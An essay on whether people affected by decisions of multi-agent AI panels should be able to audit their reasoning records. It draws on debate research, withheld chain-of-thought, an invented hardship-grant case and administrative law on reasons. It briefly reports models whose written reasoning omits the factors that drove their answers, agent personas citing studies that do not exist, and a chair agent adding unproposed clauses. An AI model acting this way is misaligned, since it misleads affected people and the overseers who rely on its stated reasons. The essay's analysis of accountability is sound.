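# Should the people affected by a multi-agent AI deliberation be able to audit its reasoning record?

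## How a panel of AI agents reaches a decision and what record it leaves

In multi-agent deliberation, several AI agents exchange messages about a case, such as a construction dispute or a grant application, before the system issues one decision. The outcome often falls on people who took no part in the exchange, such as applicants, patients, tenants or customers. A human committee usually leaves minutes, while a panel of agents can leave every message it exchanged, a log of the documents it read and the text each agent wrote before it answered. The question is whether the people affected should be able to audit that record, which means examining it against a standard, with an adverse finding as a possible result. Administrative lawyers have worked out when a public body owes people reasons, European legislators have created rights to an explanation, and computer scientists have tested whether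 a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer. Applying this work to the question requires some understanding of how these panels operate and what they write down.

### What an agent is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model set up to pursue a task in steps, usually with tools such as a database search and often with an assigned role. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) describes one such agent. An observation module takes in the starting information and the dialogue so far and estimates the facts. A planning module proposes a solution with supporting reasons, drawing on the results of any tools. A decision module accepts or declines the current proposal, and if it declines, a conversation module writes a message to the agent's partner. Each module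 uses a language model with a different prompt, which is the instructions and material sent to the model with a request.

A model retains nothing between requests, so agents on a panel can respond to one another only because a program saves their messages and includes them in later prompts. A transcript therefore exists during the deliberation, even if nobody meant to keep one for inspection. The people who run the software decide how long to keep it and who has it.

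Many current models also write private reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes how the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. OpenAI says this reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Anthropic has found that models very often act on factors their written reasoning leaves out, so that text may not be the real explanation of the answer.

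### From debate to committee

The method comes from research on accuracy. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several agents, all copies of one model, answer the same question separately. They then showed each agent the other answers, asked for an updated response, and repeated the exchange. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 67 per cent for a single agent to about 82 per cent, while a majority vote without debate reached 69 per cent. On school mathematics the advantage over a vote was smaller, 85 per cent against 81. In some cases every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still ended on the right one. Du and colleagues also found that the agents tended to agree with one another readily, and that prompts which made them less willing to change their answers led to longer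 debates and better results.

These tests used sums, chess moves and the biographies of computer scientists, where someone could check the answers. A decision on a hardship grant application can't be checked this way, so agreement among agents is weaker evidence that they are right, particularly if they agree easily.

Designers have since made the debate more like a committee, usually starting by assigning roles to the agents. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) defines structured deliberation as a process in which agents represent different viewpoints and criticise and revise one another's positions over several rounds. Roles are optional, though. The five agents in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) have fixed identifiers but no assigned roles.

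The agents then give their first opinions and begin the rounds of messages. In the experiment with the five agents, a simulated national commission has twenty rounds to choose among three designs for universal health coverage. On each turn, an agent writes free text and a line of structured data containing its preferences over the three options, its confidence, and some tags. The software appends both to the transcript, and the next agent receives them before it writes. The order of speaking can therefore matter, unlike in the experiment by Du and colleagues, where each agent received the others' answers from the previous round. Researchers can also compare the free text with the structured data to see whether a turn in the conversation later shows up in the preferences or only changes text that the committee never uses.

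A panel can decide by agreement, by a vote or by a chair's ruling. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) uses a chair in its simulation of the coalition talks that followed the 2019 Flemish election. Each party has one agent, and the chair is a *formateur*, the politician who leads the forming of a government in Belgium. After the party agents present their positions, the formateur agent drafts an agreement and refines it over four rounds. It runs on the same specially trained model as the largest party's agent but is instructed to act as a neutral broker. In early tests, a formateur without that training favoured the moderate parties, so the choice of model for the chair shifted the result.

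Van Mulders and colleagues logged every round, then used another model to trace each clause of the final agreement back to a party's opening position and its manifesto. They needed a category, "orphan", for clauses with no source in either. A chair that drafts the outcome can evidently add things that nobody on the panel proposed, which matters when the draft is a letter to an applicant.

After the ruling comes the action: the system sends the letter, say, or releases a payment.

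### Panels in use

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes ADEPT, an ethics panel that the Oxford researcher Hazem Zohny built out of language models. Each agent takes on a persona with an ethical outlook or a stakeholder's perspective. In his test case, six personas debated four possible rules for allocating scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. They made opening statements, rebutted one another and voted by secret ballot. The personas' commitments are written in plain text files that anyone can edit, and the system stores every prompt, rebuttal and vote so that outsiders can replay the debate.

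Zohny ran the case with two panels that had four personas in common. The first also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, and the second had a Kantian and a legal specialist instead. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny's own account for general readers, both panels voted four to two for the same rule, which allocated ventilators by prognosis and broke ties with a weighted lottery. Only the disability-rights advocate was in the majority both times. In the second debate, the intensive-care nurse joined the majority after the legal specialist explained the consequences of withdrawing a ventilator, while the virtue ethicist moved into the minority. Some of this may be chance, since each panel debated only once and a model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Even so, a record of the vote count alone would have left out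 nearly all the differences between the two debates.

In the same account, Zohny reports that personas sometimes cited studies that do not exist. A reader could catch this error in the full log, but not from the vote alone. Zohny calls ADEPT a laboratory and does not want it used as an oracle, though he has hospital boards and policy teams in mind as users.

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator already drafts decisions in real disputes. AAA-ICDR (2025), the association together with its international division, opened it in November 2025 to two-party construction cases that are decided on documents alone, where both sides opt in. The parties check the system's summaries of their claims and evidence and can comment on them. The system then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises where necessary and issues. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the tool as a "multi-agent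 architecture", but the association's announcement does not explain how the agents interact, so it may involve no deliberation in the sense used here. *International Arbitration*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, adds that the service took only low-value cases at first and that the association planned to extend it to other industries and larger claims in 2026. The parties consented to the procedure, and they can see an unusually large part of it because they review the summaries.

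Healthcare managers may be the next to use panels of AI agents. *On the possibilities and limitations* examines their use in deciding how to run health services. These decisions affect patients, who would seldom know that a panel existed. It focuses on whether the agents' output is reliable enough to use at all, a question that comes before whether patients should be able to audit the reasoning.

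### The parts of the record

"Reasoning record" means everything that someone keeps from a deliberation. Its parts differ in what they can be used to prove and who has them.

Ideally, the action log records the data the system read, the tools it called and the outputs it sent, with times and software versions. Jankov and Piernot observe in their November 2026 analysis, *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs. The same logs often lack the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the thresholds that shaped a particular result. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host, so a system that passed its tests in spring may behave differently in autumn. Without version records, it can be impossible to establish which configuration produced a contested outcome.

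The transcript contains the messages the agents sent one another. Whoever runs the panel software normally holds it, and this is often a supplier rather than the organisation named on the decision. The record of votes may give only a total or, as in ADEPT, list each agent's choice. A chair's summary condenses the discussion for the file. Someone, possibly the same chair agent, writes a separate statement of reasons for the person concerned. Both the summary and the statement are written after the decision, and their writer chooses what to include.

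Private reasoning is the hardest part of the record to obtain, even for the organisation that pays for it. No setting in Anthropic's service returns the raw text, and its newest models return no readable reasoning by default. A customer can request a summary, which a different model writes. The full reasoning comes back only in encrypted form, which the customer passes along unread in the next request. Anthropic says it summarises reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only to customers who opt in. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record that is always present and a summary that may be empty.

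The practice has become more restrictive over time. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a service that does give customers the chain of thought, and an organisation that runs a model on its own machines can also keep the text. But a customer of the three American companies cannot disclose the raw private reasoning, even if it wants to, because it never receives a readable copy.

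### The case of Ms A

In this invented example, a city council decides applications for hardship grants with a system it licenses from a software supplier. The council is the deployer, because it uses the system to make decisions, and also the principal, because the agents act on its behalf. The supplier is the provider, and it rents the underlying language model from a developer that never releases the model's raw private reasoning. Three assessor agents and a chair agent handle each application. The scheme allows a grant only if (p) the hardship was unavoidable and (q) household income is under the limit.

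Ms A left her job to look after her father and fell behind with the rent. In the month before she applied, her former employer paid her wages it had long owed her. The three assessors receive her form and bank statements, write first opinions, read one another's, reply once and vote.

The first assessor finds both conditions met and votes for a grant. The second accepts that the hardship was unavoidable but counts the back pay as income, which puts the household over the limit. The third excludes the back pay, which keeps the household under the limit, but considers the hardship avoidable because leaving the job was a choice. The chair announces a refusal by two votes to one, although each condition had the support of two assessors.

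The chair then writes a short summary for the council's file and a letter to Ms A. The letter sets out the two conditions and tells her that, after careful consideration by the assessment panel, her application does not meet them. It ends with a line about the council's use of an automated system and an address for requesting a review. It does not mention the vote, the back pay or her reason for leaving work.

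| Part of the record | What it contains in this case | Where it is | Has Ms A seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Times at which the system read her form and statements, looked up the scheme's rules and sent the letter; no model version | Supplier; the council has the inputs and outputs only | No |
| Transcript | Three first opinions, three replies, the chair's closing message | Supplier | No |
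| Private reasoning | What each agent wrote before each message | Raw text with the model's developer, if it still exists; encrypted copies with the supplier, which never requested summaries | No |
| Votes | Each assessor's finding on p and on q, and its vote | Supplier; the council has only the total | No |
| Chair's summary | One paragraph for the case file | Council and supplier | No |
| Statement of reasons | The letter | Council, supplier and Ms A | Yes |

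Suppose Ms A asks the council for everything it has on her case. Its officers can print her application, the vote total, the chair's paragraph and another copy of the letter. They would have to ask the supplier for the transcript and each assessor's findings, and the contract may not entitle them to a copy. The raw private reasoning, if anyone still has it, is with a developer that has no contract with the council.

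## Who can claim access to the record, and the argument for it

When Ms A asks the council why it refused her, she could want any of four things, and the council may provide only one while thinking it has provided all four.

An explanation identifies what caused the decision. In her case, the causes would include one assessor counting her back pay as income, another thinking she could have avoided the hardship, and the chair counting votes on the outcome instead of on each condition. An explanation might also be a counterfactual, which states what would have had to differ for the result to change. For example, she would probably have got the grant if the back pay had arrived after she applied.

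A justification defends the decision as right under some standard, here the rules of the scheme. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, count an explanation as one part of a justification, but explaining how a decision was made may not justify it. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, gives the example of an algorithm that rates a child as at high risk because of the parent's postcode or shopping habits. A parent who learns this knows what produced the rating but still has no reason to think it appropriate. A panel can also reason poorly and still reach a refusal that the rules support.

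A record is evidence of what happened. The American judge Henry Friendly listed the making of a record, the statement of reasons and review by a court as separate features of a fair hearing, in a well-known list that *Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw, 2007) reproduces. A person can have any one of these without the others.

An audit goes further than a record because it can end in an adverse finding. Ms A could receive the entire transcript and still have no audit if nobody has to respond to what she finds in it.

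Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, includes that need for a response in his definition of accountability. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without the possibility of consequences, Bovens thinks, the actor is only providing information. He chose "consequences" over "sanctions" because ombudsmen often obtain redress without any formal power to punish, and audit offices usually expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act on it. Openness helps a forum do its work but isn't enough to create one. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a summary by the political scientist Johan Olsen that includes all four of Ms A's possible requests: establishing facts, assigning causes, applying standards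 to conduct, and being able to sanction it.

In Ms A's case the actor has to be the council, since a language model can't pay compensation or lose its job. The forum is less obvious, because she can ask questions but can't overturn the refusal. She can only take it to someone who can, such as a review officer, an ombudsman or a court. Her part is to notice that something went wrong and care enough to complain, which is why access to the record might matter.

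### The argument in five premises

The case for giving affected people access runs as follows.

1. Whoever exercises power over a person owes that person an account of how they used it.
2. The account must give the actual grounds of the decision, not merely acceptable ones.
3. The reasoning record is evidence of the actual grounds.
4. The affected person, or someone acting for them, can use the record to find errors and challenge the decision.
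5. The gains from access outweigh its costs.

If all five hold, affected people should have access to the record. The first two are claims about what people owe one another, while the other three depend mostly on facts about models, readers and institutions.

If a critic rejects the premise that the account must give the actual grounds, a well-argued letter would already fulfil the duty. A critic who accepts that premise but doubts that the record is good evidence of the grounds should look for them elsewhere, perhaps in a replay test, which runs the same case again with one fact altered. Whether the duty requires opening the record depends on the benefits and drawbacks of doing so, because the duty is to give an account and opening the record is only one way of giving it.

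### Three people who might claim an account

In *Accountability*, Waldron (2014) distinguishes two kinds of accountability. The first is a relationship between a principal and whoever acts for them, such as a client and the estate agent who arranges their house purchase. The second, which he calls forensic accountability, exists when a tribunal can assess someone's conduct against an established norm, as when a court tries a former tyrant. Waldron thinks that in this second kind, the conduct is answerable to the law and not really to any individual.

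A principal's claim is the easiest to defend. The estate agent spends the client's money and makes commitments in her name, so she can demand an account whenever she likes, even if she trusts him completely. She also sets the standard for judging him. Waldron adds that he must, if at all possible, put the account in a form she can understand, and may not leave her to piece it together from other sources. The same reasoning applies to a person whose AI agent negotiates their phone contract, and to the council, because the panel works on its behalf. On Waldron's view, a bare transcript would not satisfy the council's claim. The council may currently be unable to get even that from its supplier, which would leave it little to pass on to Ms A.

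Ms A is at most one of the panel's principals. Pamuk describes citizens as "co-principals" of the algorithmic systems that governments run in their name, but they hold that claim together, and it concerns how officials set a system up and whom it benefits more than what is in one resident's file. Ms A's individual claim comes from the council's authority over her application, which she can't take to another council. Mashaw uses "top-down" for such relationships, in which officials hold legal power and private people depend on them.

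American and European courts usually say that officials in that position should explain themselves because reasons help a person decide whether to appeal and help a judge review the decision. Mashaw thinks this practical justification leaves out something more basic, which is that officials who exercise power without giving reasons treat a person as "a mere object of the law or political power" and ignore her ability to assess reasons for herself. Kochan (2026) reads the same passage as a statement of the respect officials owe the people they govern.

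The choice between these two answers affects who gets reasons. If reasons only serve appeals and hearings, a person with no right to either has no claim to reasons. Mashaw recalls a dissent in which Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected that result. Marshall thought that a citizen who applies for a government job should get it unless the government can give some reason for turning them down. He answered the objection that this would be too much work by saying that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." Ms A is in much the same position, since she is applying for a grant she has never had.

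Pamuk describes what can happen when a government gives no proper account of its decisions. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and would revoke the visas of those it identified. Within a month and a half, 1,400 revocations had been reported. The students received no evidence and no grounds specific to them, so they had very little to contest.

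However, being affected is not enough to create a claim. The refusal also harms Ms A's landlord, who has to wait for his rent, but he never applied for anything. Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, ties rights to the demands that one person has the authority to make of another. Ms A can demand that the council apply its scheme to her correctly, but it is hard to identify anything her landlord is entitled to demand from it.

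A negotiation shows the same gap more clearly. Suppose Ms A sells her car to pay the arrears, and the buyer uses a personal agent that consults several other agents about what to offer. One of them infers from her advertisement that she needs money quickly, and the group settles on a low bid. That discussion affects her and she would learn a lot from reading it, but she normally has no claim to see it. The agents work for the buyer, so he is the one who can demand an account from whoever runs them. He also has no authority over her, because his bid changes nothing until she accepts it, and she can compare it with other offers without knowing how he arrived at it. Access would also show her the most he was willing to pay, making it pointless for him to negotiate.

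Waldron does not discuss a case like this, but his distinction suggests that she does have a forensic claim. If the buyer's agent invented a fault in the car to bring the price down, a court could examine the record for evidence of fraud.

This defence of secrecy depends on her being able to say no. If the other party were a landlord whose agents were discussing whether to evict her, or the only employer in town, the agents would really be making a decision about her, even if it were called a negotiation. The first premise is therefore most convincing when it covers anyone, public or private, who can decide a matter for a person with no realistic way to refuse, and much less convincing when it covers everyone a decision affects.

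### Actual grounds or acceptable ones

Suppose the council's letter to Ms A had cited the income limit, added her back pay to the household's other income and shown that the total was too high. Would it matter if the panel had actually decided for a different reason?

*Reasonable Machines* (Benzmüller and Lomfeld, 2020) argues that the reasons an AI system gives for a decision need not be the ones that produced it. The paper draws on research in moral psychology suggesting that people act largely on intuition and find reasons afterwards. It argues that other people can overlook the original motive, provided that the act and the reasons comply with moral and legal standards. Benzmüller and Lomfeld would treat the output of an opaque AI system as a kind of intuition and add a component that finds reasons for it. In one version, this component searches a set of encoded legal rules for an argument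 that supports the decision, even if a different process produced it. In another, a second neural network supplies the reasons. That network would also be opaque, but Benzmüller and Lomfeld consider this less of a problem if its reasons consistently meet the required standards. The first system could eventually learn from those reasons, so that its decisions and its stated reasons gradually converged.

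*Reasonable Machines* is a research manifesto and reports no trials. Still, its proposal is stronger than its discussion of post hoc reasons suggests, because the same component would also check intended actions before the system carried them out. If the component could find no lawful argument for refusing Ms A, the system would not issue the refusal, so the component's reasons would play some part in the decision. In legal theory, Staszewski (2009) takes a related position in *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, holding that policy choices are legitimate to the extent that officials support them with explanations that free and equal citizens could reasonably accept. This standard concerns how good the explanation is, so an explanation could meet it without having influenced anyone.

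A sound argument can still conceal a decision made on improper grounds. Suppose an assessor marked Ms A down because of her surname, and the second system then found that her back pay put her over the limit. The argument would comply with the scheme and pass the check, and neither she nor the council would learn of the discrimination. If the calculation were beyond dispute, a defender of post hoc reasons could fairly reply that she was over the limit anyway and so lost nothing. But two of her three assessors thought that the back pay should not count, and when the rules allow that much disagreement, her surname may have decided the case.

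Mashaw also draws on an objection from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argues that people who tailor their reasons to each audience tend to deny that any one reason really explained what they did. A council that wrote whatever was likely to satisfy Ms A would be managing her, which is hard to reconcile with respect for her judgement. The demand for actual grounds in premise 2 extends Mashaw's argument and is not one he makes himself. He writes that people can accept a decision as legitimate if it is "explicable as a plausible instance of rational collective action", and a good post hoc reason might pass that test.

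Reasons are also supposed to limit what officials do next. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote Frederick Schauer's essay *Giving Reasons*, which argues that a person who gives a reason typically gives a rule or principle "broader than the decision itself". If the council tells Ms A that back pay counts as income, it should count it for the next applicant too. A post hoc reason could create the same commitment if somebody held the council to it. With a panel of language models, however, the reason affects later applications only if someone adds it to the agents' prompts. A stated reason that played no part in this decision and will play none in the next does not limit what the panel decides.

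The most practical objection is that the letter can lead her to use her appeal on the wrong argument. If she proves that back pay is not income under the scheme, the council can reply that the hardship was avoidable, a ground the better letter never mentioned. In a 1987 judgment that Mashaw quotes, the European Court of Justice held that workers relying on a fundamental right must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether going to court is worthwhile. The same judgment allowed the authority to send its reasons later, on request, so lateness alone is not the fault. A letter written a week after the decision can still state the actual grounds, although courts are wary of reasons that officials first produce once a case has begun.

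Premise 2 is strongest when the rules could support more than one outcome or when the real reason for the decision may have been unlawful. When a decision is purely mechanical, such as one that depends on an applicant's age, an acceptable reason that she can verify is nearly as useful to her as the real one.

### Whether a machine can give reasons in the legal sense

*The Case Against Explainability* raises a more radical doubt about whether machine-produced explanations can serve the functions that reasons serve in law at all. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues identify four of these functions. First, giving reasons improves decisions, since people who have to write reasons take more care. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, describe the same expectation about judges, that writing should make them deliberate more and keep closer to legal norms. Second, giving reasons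 supports due process by helping people contest a decision. Third, it acknowledges both the person deciding and the person concerned as rational agents. Finally, it strengthens the decision maker's authority, because people accept a decision more readily when reasons come with it.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that machine explanations do little to improve decisions, because an algorithm has no reputation to protect and doesn't use the explanation that another program generates for its output. They see little benefit for due process either. The usual techniques only roughly approximate how a model behaves. Most people can't interpret these approximations, and an organisation facing a challenge has a motive to slant them. They also argue that a machine has no agency of its own to acknowledge, and they leave open whether it can acknowledge anyone else's.

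They worry about the remaining factor, authority, because they think machines may do better than people there. They cite research in which GPT-4 gave coherent explanations for wrong answers, and other work in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with a justification that had no content. They conclude that a right to an explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good.

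Part of this argument is out of date. It concerns models from 2023 and earlier, and mainly programs that approximate a model's behaviour from outside. On a panel, the assessors' written opinions are at least an input to the final vote, so they could improve it, though they may not. Council officers also chose the system and have to answer for its refusals, and they can feel the pressure that a language model doesn't. Pamuk would demand justification from people like them. In her view, officials should defend what they set the system up to optimise, how well its designers trained it to do so, and how its benefits and burdens are distributed across society.

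The worry about authority is harder to answer, but it is a stronger objection to the letter than to access to the record. If a fluent letter persuades people whether or not it is accurate, Ms A needs something else to check it against. The record could serve that purpose, unless its fluency also makes it persuasive regardless of its accuracy.

### The evidence that the other premises need

Premise 3, that the record is evidence of the actual grounds, may hold for some parts of the record and not others. An action log can show that the system opened Ms A's bank statements, but she wants the transcript as evidence of why the agents voted as they did. To test whether it is, researchers have to alter something that changes a model's answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions the alteration. With a panel, they also have to check whether the agents' messages change any votes, since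 the agents might have reached the same result without exchanging messages.

Testing premise 4 requires experiments with readers. Researchers could plant errors in a set of decisions, give some people the record and others only the letter, and compare how many errors each group finds. They should also count false alarms and the readers who were reassured by a wrong decision. Expert help would presumably improve the results, but Pamuk warns that technical disclosure makes the public depend on specialists, who often work for the companies that built the systems. A welfare adviser with no ties to the supplier would be a safer choice for Ms A, if somebody paid for one. Finding an error achieves little unless a reviewer will act on it, so testing premise 4 also requires evidence about what happens to people's challenges.

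*Mathews v. Eldridge*, a US Supreme Court decision that Mashaw sets out, gives a usable list of what to measure for premise 5. The Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision together with the probable value of "additional or substitute" safeguards, and the burden on the government. For the hardship scheme, that means finding out what a wrongful refusal does to an applicant, how often the panel makes one, and how many of those refusals would be corrected by access to the record. These benefits have to be weighed against the drawbacks, including any loss of confidentiality. Because the test covers "substitute" safeguards, access to the record also has to do better than less burdensome measures, such as a more specific letter or a fresh decision by a council officer. If one of those corrected just as many wrongful refusals, the remaining case for showing Ms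 A the record would be Mashaw's argument that she deserves to know how the council used its power over her.

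## The duty to give reasons in administrative law

Officials whose first reason for a decision fails often offer another, so courts have had to decide which reasons count. Their rulings form much of the duty to give reasons in administrative law, the law that governs public bodies. The duty would cover Ms A's council but not a private lender that used the same software. American judges have developed an elaborate version in cases about federal agencies. Those cases would not bind a city council, but they show how a strict duty works.

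### The reasons a public body gives at the time

In the leading case, the managers of Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, bought 12,407 of its preferred shares between 1937 and 1940, while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The Commission approved a plan that gave other preferred shareholders stock in the new company but made the managers surrender the shares they had bought in return for the purchase price plus 4 per cent interest. It found no fraud and conceded that the managers had bought openly at a fair price. The reason it gave was that judges had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

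In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), a Supreme Court majority found that judges had made no rule barring company directors from trading in their company's shares. The Commission argued instead that managers have so much control over the timing of a reorganisation that only a strict ban would protect investors. The Court accepted that the Commission had the power to act on that ground. But the Commission had not done so, and a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based."

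This rule is stricter than the one for courts, since an appeal court can uphold a judgment that reached the right result for the wrong reason. Kevin Stack's *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that American courts also uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. Justice Frankfurter, who wrote the majority opinion in *Chenery*, explained that agencies are different because Congress had given the policy choice to the Commission, so judges who supplied the missing argument would be making that choice themselves.

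Justice Black, dissenting, thought the Commission's grounds were clear enough and that the majority was only making it "use more words". He predicted that the Commission could rewrite its opinion. The Commission refused the managers again, and in 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. If Ms A won a case on this rule, she would also get a new decision, which might be another refusal.

*Chenery Unmasked* argues that the rule is too rigid, because later reasons are sometimes sensible and courts already "cheat" by accepting some of them. Judges made the rule to encourage responsible agencies and efficient courts. The Constitution does not require it, so they could replace it with a more pragmatic test. An obvious case for leniency is one where the agency would certainly reach the same result again, for a good reason, after months of extra work.

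That argument is weaker for a panel of AI agents, which could reconsider Ms A's case in minutes. But that speed would also let the council rerun the panel until it produced a refusal with respectable reasons, then send her only that refusal. A reviewer would need the action log to find out how many times the panel had run.

### How good the reasons have to be

*Chenery* determines which reasons a court may consider. The usual American test of whether those reasons are good enough comes from the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the federal road safety agency had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, expecting airbags in 60 per cent of new cars. By 1981 the manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99 per cent, mostly of a type drivers could detach and leave detached. The agency decided the requirement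 might achieve little and dropped all of it. Its doubts about detachable belts gave it no reason to drop airbags too, and the Court held that it had not justified the change.

Under this test, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." It normally fails if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. Judges may not supply reasons the agency did not give, but they will uphold an unclear decision if they can reasonably work out how the agency reached it.

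Ms A's letter would probably not satisfy the duty to give reasons. It states the two conditions and the result, but no facts that connect them. She can't tell which condition she failed to meet, and nothing in the letter suggests that anyone considered whether overdue wages should count as income for the month she received them.

But agencies rarely lose under this test in the Supreme Court. Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, found that agencies had lost only five of the 64 such challenges the Court had decided since its 1982 term. They regard *State Farm* as an outlier that law professors are too fond of. They concede that the kinds of cases that reach the Court may partly explain this record, and that agencies do somewhat less well in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. Their count also ends before agencies suffered two prominent defeats, in 2019 and 2020.

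Gersen and Vermeule think this leniency is right. Agencies work with little time and incomplete information, so they can have good reasons for not looking for the best answer. On this view, the council could count every payment an applicant receives in a month as income because tracing each one would take too long. But Gersen and Vermeule would not excuse a decision that lacked even a practical reason of this kind. Ms A's panel comes close to making such a decision, since one assessor counted the back pay and two left it out, and the council had apparently given them no rule to follow.

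They also argue that experts often know things they cannot easily explain to a judge. That may justify trusting an experienced engineer whose judgements have usually turned out well. The council would have to show that its panel has a comparable track record before asking anyone to trust the panel on the same basis.

### New reasons and false reasons

The 2020 defeat concerned DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay and work. In 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security, decided to end it because the Attorney General had advised that it was unlawful. After a court found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place and wrote a memorandum that added several policy reasons. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), the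 Supreme Court refused to consider most of what she had added. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, in a passage quoted by SCOTUSblog, that an agency must defend itself on "the reasons it gave when it acted." Nielsen could have explained Duke's original reasons more fully or made a new decision for new reasons, but she could not add new reasons to the old decision.

The Court said the rule serves to make agencies answerable to the public, reassure people that the agency's reasons are more than convenient positions for a lawsuit, and keep judicial review orderly. Duke's own explanation also failed, because she had not considered ending the work permits and other benefits while continuing to protect people from deportation, or asked how far those people had come to rely on the programme.

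A year earlier, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Supreme Court (2019) had reviewed a decision for which the agency gave a timely but false reason. The Secretary of Commerce said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court found the choice reasonable on the evidence, but internal papers showed that he had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question but saw his own job as to "find the best rationale". Commerce officials tried two other offices before the Secretary himself persuaded the Justice Department to make the request. The Court concluded that the sole stated reason was apparently "contrived" and sent the decision back.

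This is the closest the American cases come to requiring that an agency's stated reasons be its real ones, and the majority kept the holding narrow. An agency may still have other, unstated reasons, including political ones. Courts normally inquire into officials' thinking only on a strong showing of bad faith. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any policy would now allege pretext and demand the internal files.

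How the pretext came to light may be the most important fact about the census case for people who want access to a reasoning record. The Secretary's published explanation was good enough to pass the ordinary test. He disclosed in a later memorandum that Commerce had approached the Justice Department first. That led the challengers to ask for more material, and the government eventually agreed to add over 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record.

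### Europe and England

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a right to good administration, which includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions" and a person's right to see their own file, subject to confidentiality. The article binds the EU's own institutions. National authorities have a similar duty under the general principles of EU law when they apply that law, as in the 1987 judgment on workers' rights, but a purely local hardship scheme would usually fall outside that duty. The Court of Justice requires the institution to state its reasoning clearly enough for the person to understand the decision and for a court to review it. The statement does not have to address every point of fact and law, and how much it must contain depends on the context.

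English common law has no general duty to give reasons. Parliament has imposed one in many settings, and elsewhere judges ask whether fairness requires it. In *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Doody* (1993), four men serving life sentences for murder wanted to know how the Home Secretary had fixed the minimum period each had to serve. He had consulted the judges but did not tell the prisoners what the judges had recommended. The House of Lords held that the Home Secretary must tell a prisoner the substance of the judges' advice in time for the prisoner to respond, and must give reasons if he departs from it. Lord Mustill reasoned that a prisoner who knew only his crime and the number of years had almost no way to find out whether the decision had gone wrong.

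English law allows short reasons. In *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), a planning case, the House of Lords required reasons that let the reader understand why the decision went as it did and how the decision maker resolved the main disputed issues. English judges are also wary of reasons that change after the decision. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), the Court of Appeal would not let a council defend a homelessness decision on a different ground from the one in its decision letter.

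American law requires the most detailed reasons when an agency makes a rule for the whole country, as in the seatbelt case. The agency must then address the evidence and the obvious alternatives. The law can require much less when an agency turns down one person. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main federal statute on agency decisions, requires only "a brief statement of the grounds for denial", and not even that if the denial is self-explanatory. The English test may therefore help Ms A more than the well-known American one. The main disputed issues in her case are whether back pay counts and whether she could have avoided leaving her job, so a letter that addressed neither would be inadequate wherever the English test applied.

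### Three defects in Ms A's letter

In *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, Eidelson, a Harvard law professor who had represented some of the challengers in the DACA case, finds three kinds of defective explanation in the DACA and census judgments. A post hoc explanation comes after the agency has acted. A buck-passing explanation denies responsibility for a choice that was the agency's to make, and a pretextual one gives a reason other than the real one.

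Eidelson is mainly interested in voters, who need to know why a government acted before they can judge it. He compares a man who stays away from an elderly relative for fear of infecting her with one who stays away to watch television. They do the same thing, but people would think very differently of them. Ms A has a more personal interest in the council's reasons, but her letter could have any of these defects.

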